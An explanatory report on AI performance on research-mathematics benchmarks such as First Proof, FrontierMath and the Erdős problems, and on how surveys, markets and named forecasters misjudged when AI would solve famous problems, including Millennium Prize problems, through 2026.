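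The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the AI systems would solve it. Guth's problem had taken about two weeks at a third of normal working time, but none of the systems made substantial progress on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked on problem 6 for four to five months, but both the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it essentially flawlessly.

The way the organisers chose the problems also affected the score. They tried candidate problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. The batch was therefore harder for AI than a random sample of short lemmas would have been. But the eight-page limit on human proofs excluded long arguments, which make up much of research. The screening lowered the score and the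 page limit raised it, but the results don't show which effect was larger.

### Nine out of ten by October

In June, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called AI models useful but deeply flawed research assistants. AI systems did much better on a third batch of ten problems. First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of them and that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven with direct prompts. At least one system solved each problem correctly, if weaknesses in writing and citation are set aside.

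Astra's run cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra but cost $1,888, about 50 times as much. First Proof describes this result as two more correct answers than ProofCouncil gave in the previous batch, although referees passed only six of its answers then. The organisers seem to be counting problem 6, which they thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved without the server errors.

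This time the organisers raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages and penalised wrong answers, while blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the marking changed. The improvement is still too large to ignore, especially given the higher page limit.

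The penalty led at least one system to hold back answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the five systems solved 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 problems, and one of them left five blank. This was Siege, a harness from Anthropic, judging by the results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). In total, the systems submitted 45 answers, and 23 were correct. Ten of the other 22 came from a harness built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning one anybody can download. The four systems based on closed models got 23 out of 35 right, or 66%. Some of their other 12 answers may have been honest partial results.

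Reviewers found the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That puts it about ten months behind, whereas Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months on general benchmarks. A forecast about AI that is right for closed models could therefore be wrong for models that a university can run on its own computers.

The systems still wrote badly. Reviewers considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for quality of explanation.

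### What counts as solving an Erdős problem?

Problems listed as open on the website that tracks Paul Erdős's problems may already have been solved, which limits their use as a test set. The site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one. That is a much weaker condition than decades of failed attempts. OpenAI discovered this when it announced ten "solutions" that were already in the literature.

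A few months later, Google DeepMind ran its Gemini-based agent Aletheia on 700 problems with this label. The study settled 13 of them, eight by finding solutions that already existed in the literature and only five with new solutions that the agent found by itself. Combining these numbers with the grading results gives very different headlines for the same experiment:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Divided by | Rate |
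|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer to some reading of the question | 63 | 200 graded answers | 32% |
| A correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| A problem settled, including from old papers | 13 | 700 problems | 1.9% |
| A new solution by the agent alone | 5 | 700 problems | 0.7% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how many open problems the agent solved, but it is still rough. People graded only 200 answers, so the rest could include correct ones that nobody recognised. Some of the 700 problems weren't really open, and more old solutions may turn up. Liu already counts four autonomous solutions instead of five, which would lower the rate to 0.6%.

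Similar difficulties arise even when Lean checks the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a search agent that attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in *Formal Conjectures* and proved or disproved nine. The nine came from only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. The agent clearly resolved just four of the seven.

Other collections need the same upkeep. When reviewers rechecked the problems in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), they removed a question about groups whose answer was already in the literature. They also moved four problems solved during 2026 to a separate set, which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known results.

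### Choosing the hard ones in advance

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, has criticised its use as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI solved had been forgotten until the site made them popular, and their solutions were often simple variations on well-known methods. An AI company that tries every problem on the list will solve the neglected ones first, and the total number solved doesn't show how many were neglected.

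For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom went through 652 open problems and picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A person's solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 formal statements. Each of five models had one attempt at each statement, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

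Astra also disproved what Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no fraction works. This cost $405, which was over the budget limit, so the result does not count towards the 3%.

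With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68, or 7%. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Running the same model again would probably not have raised the score much.

Bloom's selection removes the easy problems, but it also biases the score downward, because it includes only problems that were still open in August 2026, after AI systems had already solved some of the best ones. Adamczewski and Bloom name three famous Erdős problems that AI had solved by then, including the unit-distance conjecture. Adding those three would raise the score from 2 out of 68 to 5 out of 71, or 7%. That isn't a fair score for Astra, since other models and larger budgets may have been involved, but it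 shows how much excluding problems AI has already solved can lower a benchmark score.

OpenAI's October success rate of about 9% also came from a different set of problems, so it doesn't show that its newest model was three times as good as Astra. To measure the improvement, someone would have to run both models on the same problems with the same budget.

### What would a full score mean?

The four designs fail in different places:

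| | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | FrontierMath: Open Problems | *First Proof* | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a model have seen the answer? | Only if private material leaked | Not in full, but a little-known paper may contain most of it | Unlikely, though a similar proof may be public | Not in full, as of August 2026 |
| How does the choice of problems affect the score? | Favours questions with a definite answer | Favours concrete objects; some problems may be impossible | Short proofs make it easier; screening makes it harder | Excludes easy problems and those AI had already solved |
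| Who grades? | A program | A program, then a mathematician | Two or three specialists per answer in the second batch | Lean |
| What would a full score show? | AI can answer very hard questions that people have already solved | AI can find objects that have defeated specialists | AI can prove short research statements when someone supplies them | AI can settle many of the best-known questions in Erdős's fields |

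*First Proof* is the most useful of these tests for forecasting trustworthy proofs, because its referees judge the whole argument and its failures are public. But each batch has only ten problems, and a system with a true success rate of 70% would still solve nine or more of them about 15% of the time. One batch is therefore weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than Astra, even before allowing for differences in cost.

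FrontierMath Erdős has the most reliable grader, but it can understate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising standard theory that Lean's library lacks. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom says that in many areas, formalising an argument is much harder than finding an intuitive one that seems to work. Open Problems avoids this difficulty, which is one reason Bloom supports both benchmarks.

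Bloom thinks solving everything in Open Problems would put AI at or beyond the frontier of research in many areas, but only "for a certain type of question". For him, the important test is whether AI invents new techniques. He pictures existing knowledge as a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. AI had been very good at filling those gaps with known ideas, but it was unclear whether it could push the boundary outwards. A score can't settle this, so Bloom advises reading the solutions to see whether their methods help with other problems.

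Daniel Litt doubts that anyone could recognise a full score, since some of the problems may be unanswerable. He expected AI to solve a series of easier problems over the next months and years, followed by a lull. He also pointed out that several problems require only an improvement on an existing record. For those, experts will have to check whether each solution contains a new idea or just more computing.

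Dan Romik stressed that even success on the hardest problems would not mean that AI had overtaken people in mathematical research as a whole. The benchmark's format favours counterexamples. Romik noted that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify, because a program could check a nontrivial zero off the critical line, but a proof would not. The benchmark therefore could not have recorded November's proof of the hypothesis.

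Romik also predicted at least one "genuinely dramatic" AI proof within a year, and he was right. He was too cautious in expecting any breakthrough proofs in that year to be fairly short and to consist mostly of counterexamples or rare objects. OpenAI's October proof about the zeta function was long, and most of the results in that release were not counterexamples.

None of the four tests requires a system to come up with the question. Abouzaid and colleagues describe proving a well-formed statement as the final and best-specified stage of research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt as saying that he often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. In *First Proof*, the contributors had worked out what to prove before the AI systems started.

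## How accurate were the surveys, markets and bets?

Most forecasts put AI's mathematical successes too late, sometimes by decades, but some low forecasts were right and a few people expected results too early. The wording of a question often mattered as much as the forecaster's view of AI, because several questions resolve only when a journal or prize committee acts, long after somebody has finished the mathematics.

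### A tournament from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports early results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 people who took part in 2022 included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

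Four of those answers concerned AI benchmarks. One concerned gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The others concerned scores on MATH (contest problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, followed by the group's Brier and logarithmic scores, which are calculated by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event that came true. Lower scores are better.

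| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier | Log | Experts | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 2.38 | 21.4% | 0.62 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 2.63 | 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 2.60 | 24.6% | 0.58 | 1.55 |

A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69, better than both groups on all four questions. On the olympiad question, the experts' probability was nearly four times as high as the superforecasters', but their Brier scores differ by only 0.12. Their logarithmic scores differ much more.

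Bad luck is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' errors. If their probabilities had been right and the four outcomes independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. The outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised every score at once. But the chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. For the experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

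The experts may have understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and the experts were also more optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' forecasts were also further off for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

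### A bet at 16% and a market at 45%

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, also made a bet about the olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 post, gives Yudkowsky's probability as 16%. Christiano suggested that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won, but give Christiano only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if Christiano won.

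Those factors follow from Bayes' rule if Christiano's own probability was about 8%. The rule scales each person's weight in proportion to the probability he gave to what happened. The gold-level results of July 2025 therefore favoured Yudkowsky by 16/8, a factor of two, whereas a failure to reach gold would have favoured Christiano by 92/84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky's forecast was still poor in absolute terms, with a Brier score of 0.71 and a logarithmic score of 1.83. Christiano also noted that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so an observer could reasonably update less.

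Christiano gave 4% to a related claim about solving the contest's hardest problem. That forecast is harder to grade because AlphaProof solved the last problem of the 2024 contest, which almost no contestant managed, but Google's systems took days instead of the hours students had.

By the summer of 2025, forecasters had seen the silver-medal result and a year of further progress. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had 2,900 traders and a volume of 5 million in play money. On 12 July, a week before OpenAI announced its gold-level score, the price was 45%. That gives a Brier score of 0.30 and a logarithmic score of 0.80, slightly worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. Forecasters had moved a long way since 2022, but days before the contest they were still unsure of the result.

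### What the expert panel expected on Millennium problems

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts from industry, academia and policy. Among the 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

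The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among the experts and 20.5% among the panel's superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Individual forecasts varied widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%.

AI met the plain meaning of this question in September 2026. If the question were resolved on that basis, the 60% forecast for 2040 would have a Brier score of 0.16 and a logarithmic score of 0.51, and the 20.4% forecast for 2030 would have scores of 0.63 and 1.59.

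Under the stricter formal definition, AI "substantially" assisted only if five specialists in the problem's field would agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, might lead such a panel to disagree. For now it is only a small complication, because Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

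The larger complication is that the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise the solution.

### How a forecast near zero can be right

Under the *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Under the full rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), the institute alone decides whether a solution is generally accepted, and it does not have to explain its decision.

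LEAP also asked about 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and a coauthor of the LEAP work, found the two-year rule and realised that the institute could recognise a solution by the end of 2027 only if a journal had published it by the end of 2025. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026), OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. That was more than eight months too late to affect the 2027 question.

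Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.0004 if the question resolves no, as it almost certainly will. A forecaster who foresaw everything AI would do in 2026 but didn't read the question's rules might have answered 90%. That answer would get a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30, about as bad as the superforecasters' average on the AI questions of 2022.

The rule makes the 2030 question uncertain too. If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, a journal has to publish a proof by the end of 2028, and the institute then has to act quickly. It has awarded only one of these prizes, for the Poincaré conjecture, and Mayland counts seven years between publication and the institute's announcement. With the same delay, the institute would announce a prize for a proof published in late 2026 in late 2033.

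In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the Riemann announcement historic but expects an "arduous" journey to the human understanding that the prize requires. The institute believes that the principles behind its rules are still valid and that evaluating slowly is still valuable.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. If the institute recognises a proof in time, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.36 and the median expert's 0.63. If it doesn't, Mayland will get 0.16 and the median expert 0.04. The panel could therefore get the better (lower) score even if Mayland was closer about the mathematics, because the institute might recognise a proof too late. Some panellists may have read the rules and lowered their forecasts for this reason, as Mayland suggested.

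### Prices and medians on the forecasting sites

Forecasting sites ran many questions on the Millennium problems. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users, Manifold runs markets with play money, and Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade on events with real money.

Some of the low forecasts on these sites were correct. The Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period up to the end of June 2025, and 73 forecasters gave a median of 1%. No AI system had solved one by then, so the median forecast's Brier score is 0.0001. Looking only at forecasts about events that later happened leaves out cases like this and makes forecasters seem worse than they are.

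At least one Metaculus forecast was not late. By January 2025, the question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed to new predictions with 182 forecasters and a median of 58%. If the results of 2026 count as solutions, the forecast's Brier score is 0.18, the best on any of these questions where the optimists were right.

One group of Metaculus forecasters thought a solution before 2028 more likely than not. Ten months later, 61 forecasters on a related question put the next solution in September 2031, with only a 25% chance that it would come before October 2028. The wording of the two questions may explain part of the gap, but it's hard to treat either forecast as the overall view of Metaculus users when they differ this much.

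Other questions were specifically about AI. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the probability at 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as the next solution, that forecast's Brier score is 0.38. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) also requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

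Under the rules of Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, people may train and prompt the model but may not contribute any mathematical insight. The price was 31% in July 2025. In the same month, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had a central date of March 2034.

Two more Manifold markets were about the Riemann hypothesis. In February 2026, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had only 16 traders, who put 75% on no proof, 20% on people and AI working together, 3% on AI alone and 1.7% on people alone. In April, 38 traders in *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* gave it a 3% chance. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026, but the person who proved it worked at Anthropic, not OpenAI, so 3% was an excellent forecast of the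 event as worded.

| Date | Source | Event | Forecasters | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Metaculus | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 182 | 58% | Yes, if publication isn't required |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves one by itself before 2030, with a journal paper or Clay's acceptance | 173 | 31% | Open |
| July 2025 | Manifold | Year in which AI solves one | 53 | 2034 | Probably far too late |
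| November 2025 | isinlor | AI solves the next one | 230 | 38% | Probably yes |
| February 2026 | Manifold | Riemann proof by people and AI by 2028, in a prestigious journal | 16 | 20% | Proof exists, journal paper doesn't |
| April 2026 | Manifold | OpenAI first to prove Riemann before 2027 | 38 | 3% | No |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | AI solves one independently, with a journal paper | 17 | 2035 | Open |

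The clearest mistake in the other direction was in a real-money market. The Kalshi contract shown in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* pays out only when the Clay Institute announces an award. In June 2026, its prices were 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035.

The 13% price shown on Solflare was much too high. An award in 2027 would need a solution published by the end of 2025, and in June 2026 nobody knew of one. A trader could have worked this out from the institute's website without any opinion about AI. A bet against the award would have lost only if the institute changed its rules or mathematicians accepted an overlooked older paper. Solflare doesn't show how much money people had put into the contract, so a few careless trades may have set the price.

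The same contract requires a positive proof of the problem "as originally stated" and excludes disproofs. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes could cause a dispute under this rule, because a trader could argue that OpenAI's result is a disproof of smoothness, even though it counts as an answer under Clay's official formulation.

Forecasts about benchmarks were bolder. The 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* settled on 42.4%. The best score at the benchmark's launch was less than 2%. Many of them may have updated late in the year, when most of the gains were already visible. But they were evidently willing to predict a twentyfold rise in a benchmark score, while forecasts for famous open problems stayed in the 2030s or later.

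### The last weeks before the Riemann proof

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis moved closer to the actual date during 2026 but never came near it. In November 2025, 21 Metaculus users who forecast all six remaining Millennium problems gave December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate on another Metaculus question, which asked only about the Riemann hypothesis, was still in the 2040s in July 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives 2035 as the central estimate days before the announcement. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before that.

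Mowshowitz thinks it is slightly unfair to treat the 2035 figure as a current forecast, because many users rarely update their numbers. Users who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Still, nobody has identified a sizeable group of forecasters who expected one in 2026.

Forecasting was harder because the best public evidence pointed the other way. In August, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, a team at Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but Claude quickly gave up and worked on a similar-sounding question. The approach that succeeded began two months later. Levent Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz describes, runs from a result that OpenAI released on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Those 41 days are shorter than the interval between rounds of most surveys.

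Claude's forecast was worse than the crowd's. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The logarithmic score for 0.05% is 7.6, twice as bad as the superforecasters' score on olympiad gold. Claude's biggest error was to ignore the obvious possibility that somebody might be asking because a proof had just appeared.

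Forecasters did much better on whether the Riemann hypothesis was true than on when it would be proved. On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, which assumes that someone settles it by 2100, 63 forecasters gave a probability of 92%, for a Brier score of 0.006. People had plenty of evidence about the zeros of the zeta function but very little about when a proof would come.

Kalshi also has a market on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the proof, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction but says the original price was too low. Traders put the chance of a resolution in the last 37 days of 2026 at 16%, which Mowshowitz also considers too high. With less than four weeks left in the year, that looks like another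 forecast that was too early.

### Predictions by named people

Some of these predictions are too vague to score. In a mid-2010s panel discussion with Tao and several other eminent mathematicians, only Maxim Kontsevich thought human-level AI in mathematics was plausible within their lifetimes, and he wasn't sure that building it was a good idea. Tao imagined something closer to brute-force search, with human mathematicians fleshing out the results. Kontsevich was closer to what happened, but "within our lifetimes" covers so many decades that his prediction could have come true even if the date he had in mind was off by thirty years.

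In 2023, Tao forecast that AI would be a trustworthy co-author by 2026. His forecast has held up well, although the AI proofs in the *First Proof* test of June 2026 were still too unreliable for most people to want AI as a co-author. The October results were much better.

The strongest evidence comes from a note dated 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). It lists a human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote the proof "with heavy AI assistance" and formalised it in Lean. Tao also records heavy AI use in Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes result. Both results are examples of AI-assisted research, but neither would satisfy a forecasting question that requires AI to work alone.

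Tao was roughly right about when AI would be useful to mathematicians, but his forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, made a month before it was proved, was 24 years too late. Skill at one kind of forecast apparently doesn't carry over to the other. Gary Marcus was also too pessimistic about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Häggström, in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting an ambition to have AI solve it. A rival company produced the proof 26 months later.

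The best-timed prediction came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Mayland, Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Later press coverage suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. His estimate pointed to the middle of 2026, about two months before OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, announced its proof on 8 September.

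Mayland gave this remark more weight than anything else in his forecast, but had to decide whether it was serious or hype. He had reason to suspect hype, because Hassabis gave no probability, had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic and said only that the company "might" be that close. But Hassabis also knew far more than outsiders about what DeepMind was working on.

The most instructive bet is between Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. They made it in March 2025. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt wins $250 if, by 2030, AI cannot autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, published in 2025. Otherwise he pays $750. Litt is the judge.

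Litt wins $250 if AI fails and loses $750 if it succeeds, so he can expect to gain only if the probability of success is below 25%. He thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper, so his doubts were about whether it could produce one autonomously.

Litt became somewhat more optimistic over the following year, but he still underestimated AI. In an interview with Epoch AI about its new set of open problems, he expected AI to resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within the next year, meaning published ones that someone had ideally spent at least a few hours on. He thought AI might already have resolved one or two. In May 2026, an AI system disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a much bigger result than he had forecast. He also judged the models "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. The Jacobian conjecture, which belongs largely to algebraic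 geometry, was resolved in July, and the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory, was resolved in November.

Litt conceded the bet in early August, after OpenAI released its ten results. He hadn't lost yet, because no AI system had written a qualifying number theory paper, but he expected one very soon. His concession was therefore a new forecast, and the bet can't be used to date the arrival of autonomous AI research until such a paper appears.

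### Why were most forecasts late?

Judging by past solutions, the Millennium problems looked very hard. Mayland estimated that the seven problems had been around for an average of about 100 years, and mathematicians had solved one, which gives a rate of one solution in 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution to the remaining six problems in the five years from 2026 to 2030 (30 problem-years) is 1 − e^(−30/700), or about 4%. Multiplying the rate by ten raises the chance to only about 35%. Counting instead from 2000, when the institute announced the prizes, gives one solution in 25 years and an 18% chance over five years.

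The LEAP forecasters, whose median was about 20%, therefore already expected AI to make a considerable difference. They didn't expect a break as sharp as the one djbinder later measured, from a record of four famous problems in a year to 32 in six months. The rate rose at least sixteenfold, and forecasters had little precedent for that in the history of mathematics.

Forecasting habits that work on other subjects made predictions about AI worse. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. Both rules do well when most variables move slowly and most dramatic events don't happen, and superforecasters earn their reputation largely on questions like that. For AI benchmarks the two rules give very different answers, and extending the trend was more accurate.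 An interviewer in the Epoch AI conversation extrapolated FrontierMath scores and expected saturation by the end of the next year. By September 2026 AI had solved every problem in the hardest tier. Only 23% of the LEAP experts had predicted saturation by the end of 2030.

There was no useful trend in famous problems solved by AI until mid-2026. Litt described number theorists who could predict with reasonable accuracy when someone would solve a particular problem, because they already knew an algorithm and only had to work out when computers would be fast enough to run it. But nobody knew how much computing power would be enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, or whether any amount would be.

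Mathematicians also misjudged what research requires. Litt told Be Giant that he had assumed a model able to write one *Annals*-quality paper could write any of them. The models still lacked many human skills but made up for them with superhuman knowledge, so forecasters were wrong to wait for the missing skills to appear.

This hurt forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis most, because people expected AI to prove it only after doing almost everything else. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Two years later Sutherland was among the first to publish checks of the proof. Anyone who believes that proving the hypothesis requires AI that surpasses people at nearly everything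 can't consistently expect the proof before that AI.

Thin markets are a weaker explanation. A question with 17 forecasters and stale predictions gives a noisy estimate, but noise should produce errors in both directions. The Manifold market with 16 traders put the chance of a Riemann proof by 2028 at about 25%, which was much closer than the 2035 estimate on Metaculus. The olympiad market had 2,900 traders and was still slightly below 50% a week before the event. Stale predictions lag when news keeps arriving in one direction, so they probably account for part of the Riemann error. They can't account for most of it, because Tao's estimate was fresh and even later.

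Strict question wording explains more of the error. In November 2025 the Metaculus median for the next Millennium solution by anyone was September 2031. For a journal-published solution by an AI working independently, it was June 2035, nearly four years later. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) shows the same effect. In August 2025, a month after closed models reached gold level, 296 forecasters expected an open-source model to need another year. But the 2031 date was five years late even without the extra conditions, and wording does not explain the 2.3% forecast on olympiad gold. Wording mainly affects questions whose resolution depends on journals or the Clay Institute.

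The people with the best information were mostly unable or unwilling to share it. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only eleven days after it began training the model, so outsiders could not account for that model in their forecasts. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading on the prize contract, which is fair to other traders but excludes the few people who could have corrected the price. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer and writer Patrick McKenzie, who said he stayed out of the P versus NP market because he didn't think he had a better "whisper network" than the other buyers.

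## Which parts of mathematical research are still to be forecast?

Nearly all the forecasts that predicted too late a date were about when AI would answer a question someone had already posed. Some of those questions are still open, and the pace of progress in 2026 gives forecasters a first basis for estimating when AI will answer them. But mathematicians also choose questions, invent definitions, explain results and run projects from start to finish. Forecasters have much less evidence for predicting when AI will do this work, because hardly anyone has measured how well AI does it.

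### Which Millennium problems are left?

Three of the seven Millennium problems are still wholly open, and so is half of a fourth. This was the position at the end of November, according to 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*:

| Problem | Proved so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | All of it, by Perelman | Nothing |
| Riemann hypothesis | All of it, in Lean | An explanation that people can follow |
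| Navier–Stokes | Speeds can become infinite when a force acts on the fluid | A key computation behind the announced result without a force |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | The theory exists | The mass gap |
| P versus NP | Nothing that settles it | All of it |
| Hodge conjecture | Partial results from OpenAI, without independent checks | The full conjecture |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Partial results from OpenAI, without independent checks | The full conjecture |

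Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds quarks together inside protons. Solving the problem requires a rigorous version of the theory and a proof that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, called the mass gap. The Hodge conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture gives a way to tell how many solutions in fractions certain cubic equations have.

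OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills existence proof on 26 October and gave it to a five-member committee it chose. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. A forecasting question that relied on OpenAI's Lean statement would have resolved yes before anyone knew whether the theory was Yang–Mills theory.

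AI companies have also reported two results close to P versus NP. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a related conjecture about how slow certain searches have to be. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of what *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) calls a warm-up problem from the late 1970s. Neither result settles P versus NP, and nobody knows how much harder it is.

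### What if the pace of 2026 continued?

A trend forecast could start from djbinder's count, in which 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems were solved in six months. Suppose every open problem on the list has the same constant chance of being solved per unit of time, a rate statisticians call the hazard, λ. After t years, a fraction e^(−λt) of the problems should still be open. Since 68% were open after half a year, e^(−0.5λ) = 0.68, so λ = −ln(0.68)/0.5 ≈ 0.77 per year. Half of the remaining 68 would then be solved in ln(2)/0.77 ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months, and about three would still be open at the end of 2030.

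This forecast is very sensitive to its assumptions:

| Assumption | Time for half of the remaining problems to fall |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, best estimate | 11 months |
| Constant hazard, 95% range for 32 independent results | 8 to 16 months |
| Constant hazard, but results come in linked groups of four | 6 to 28 months |
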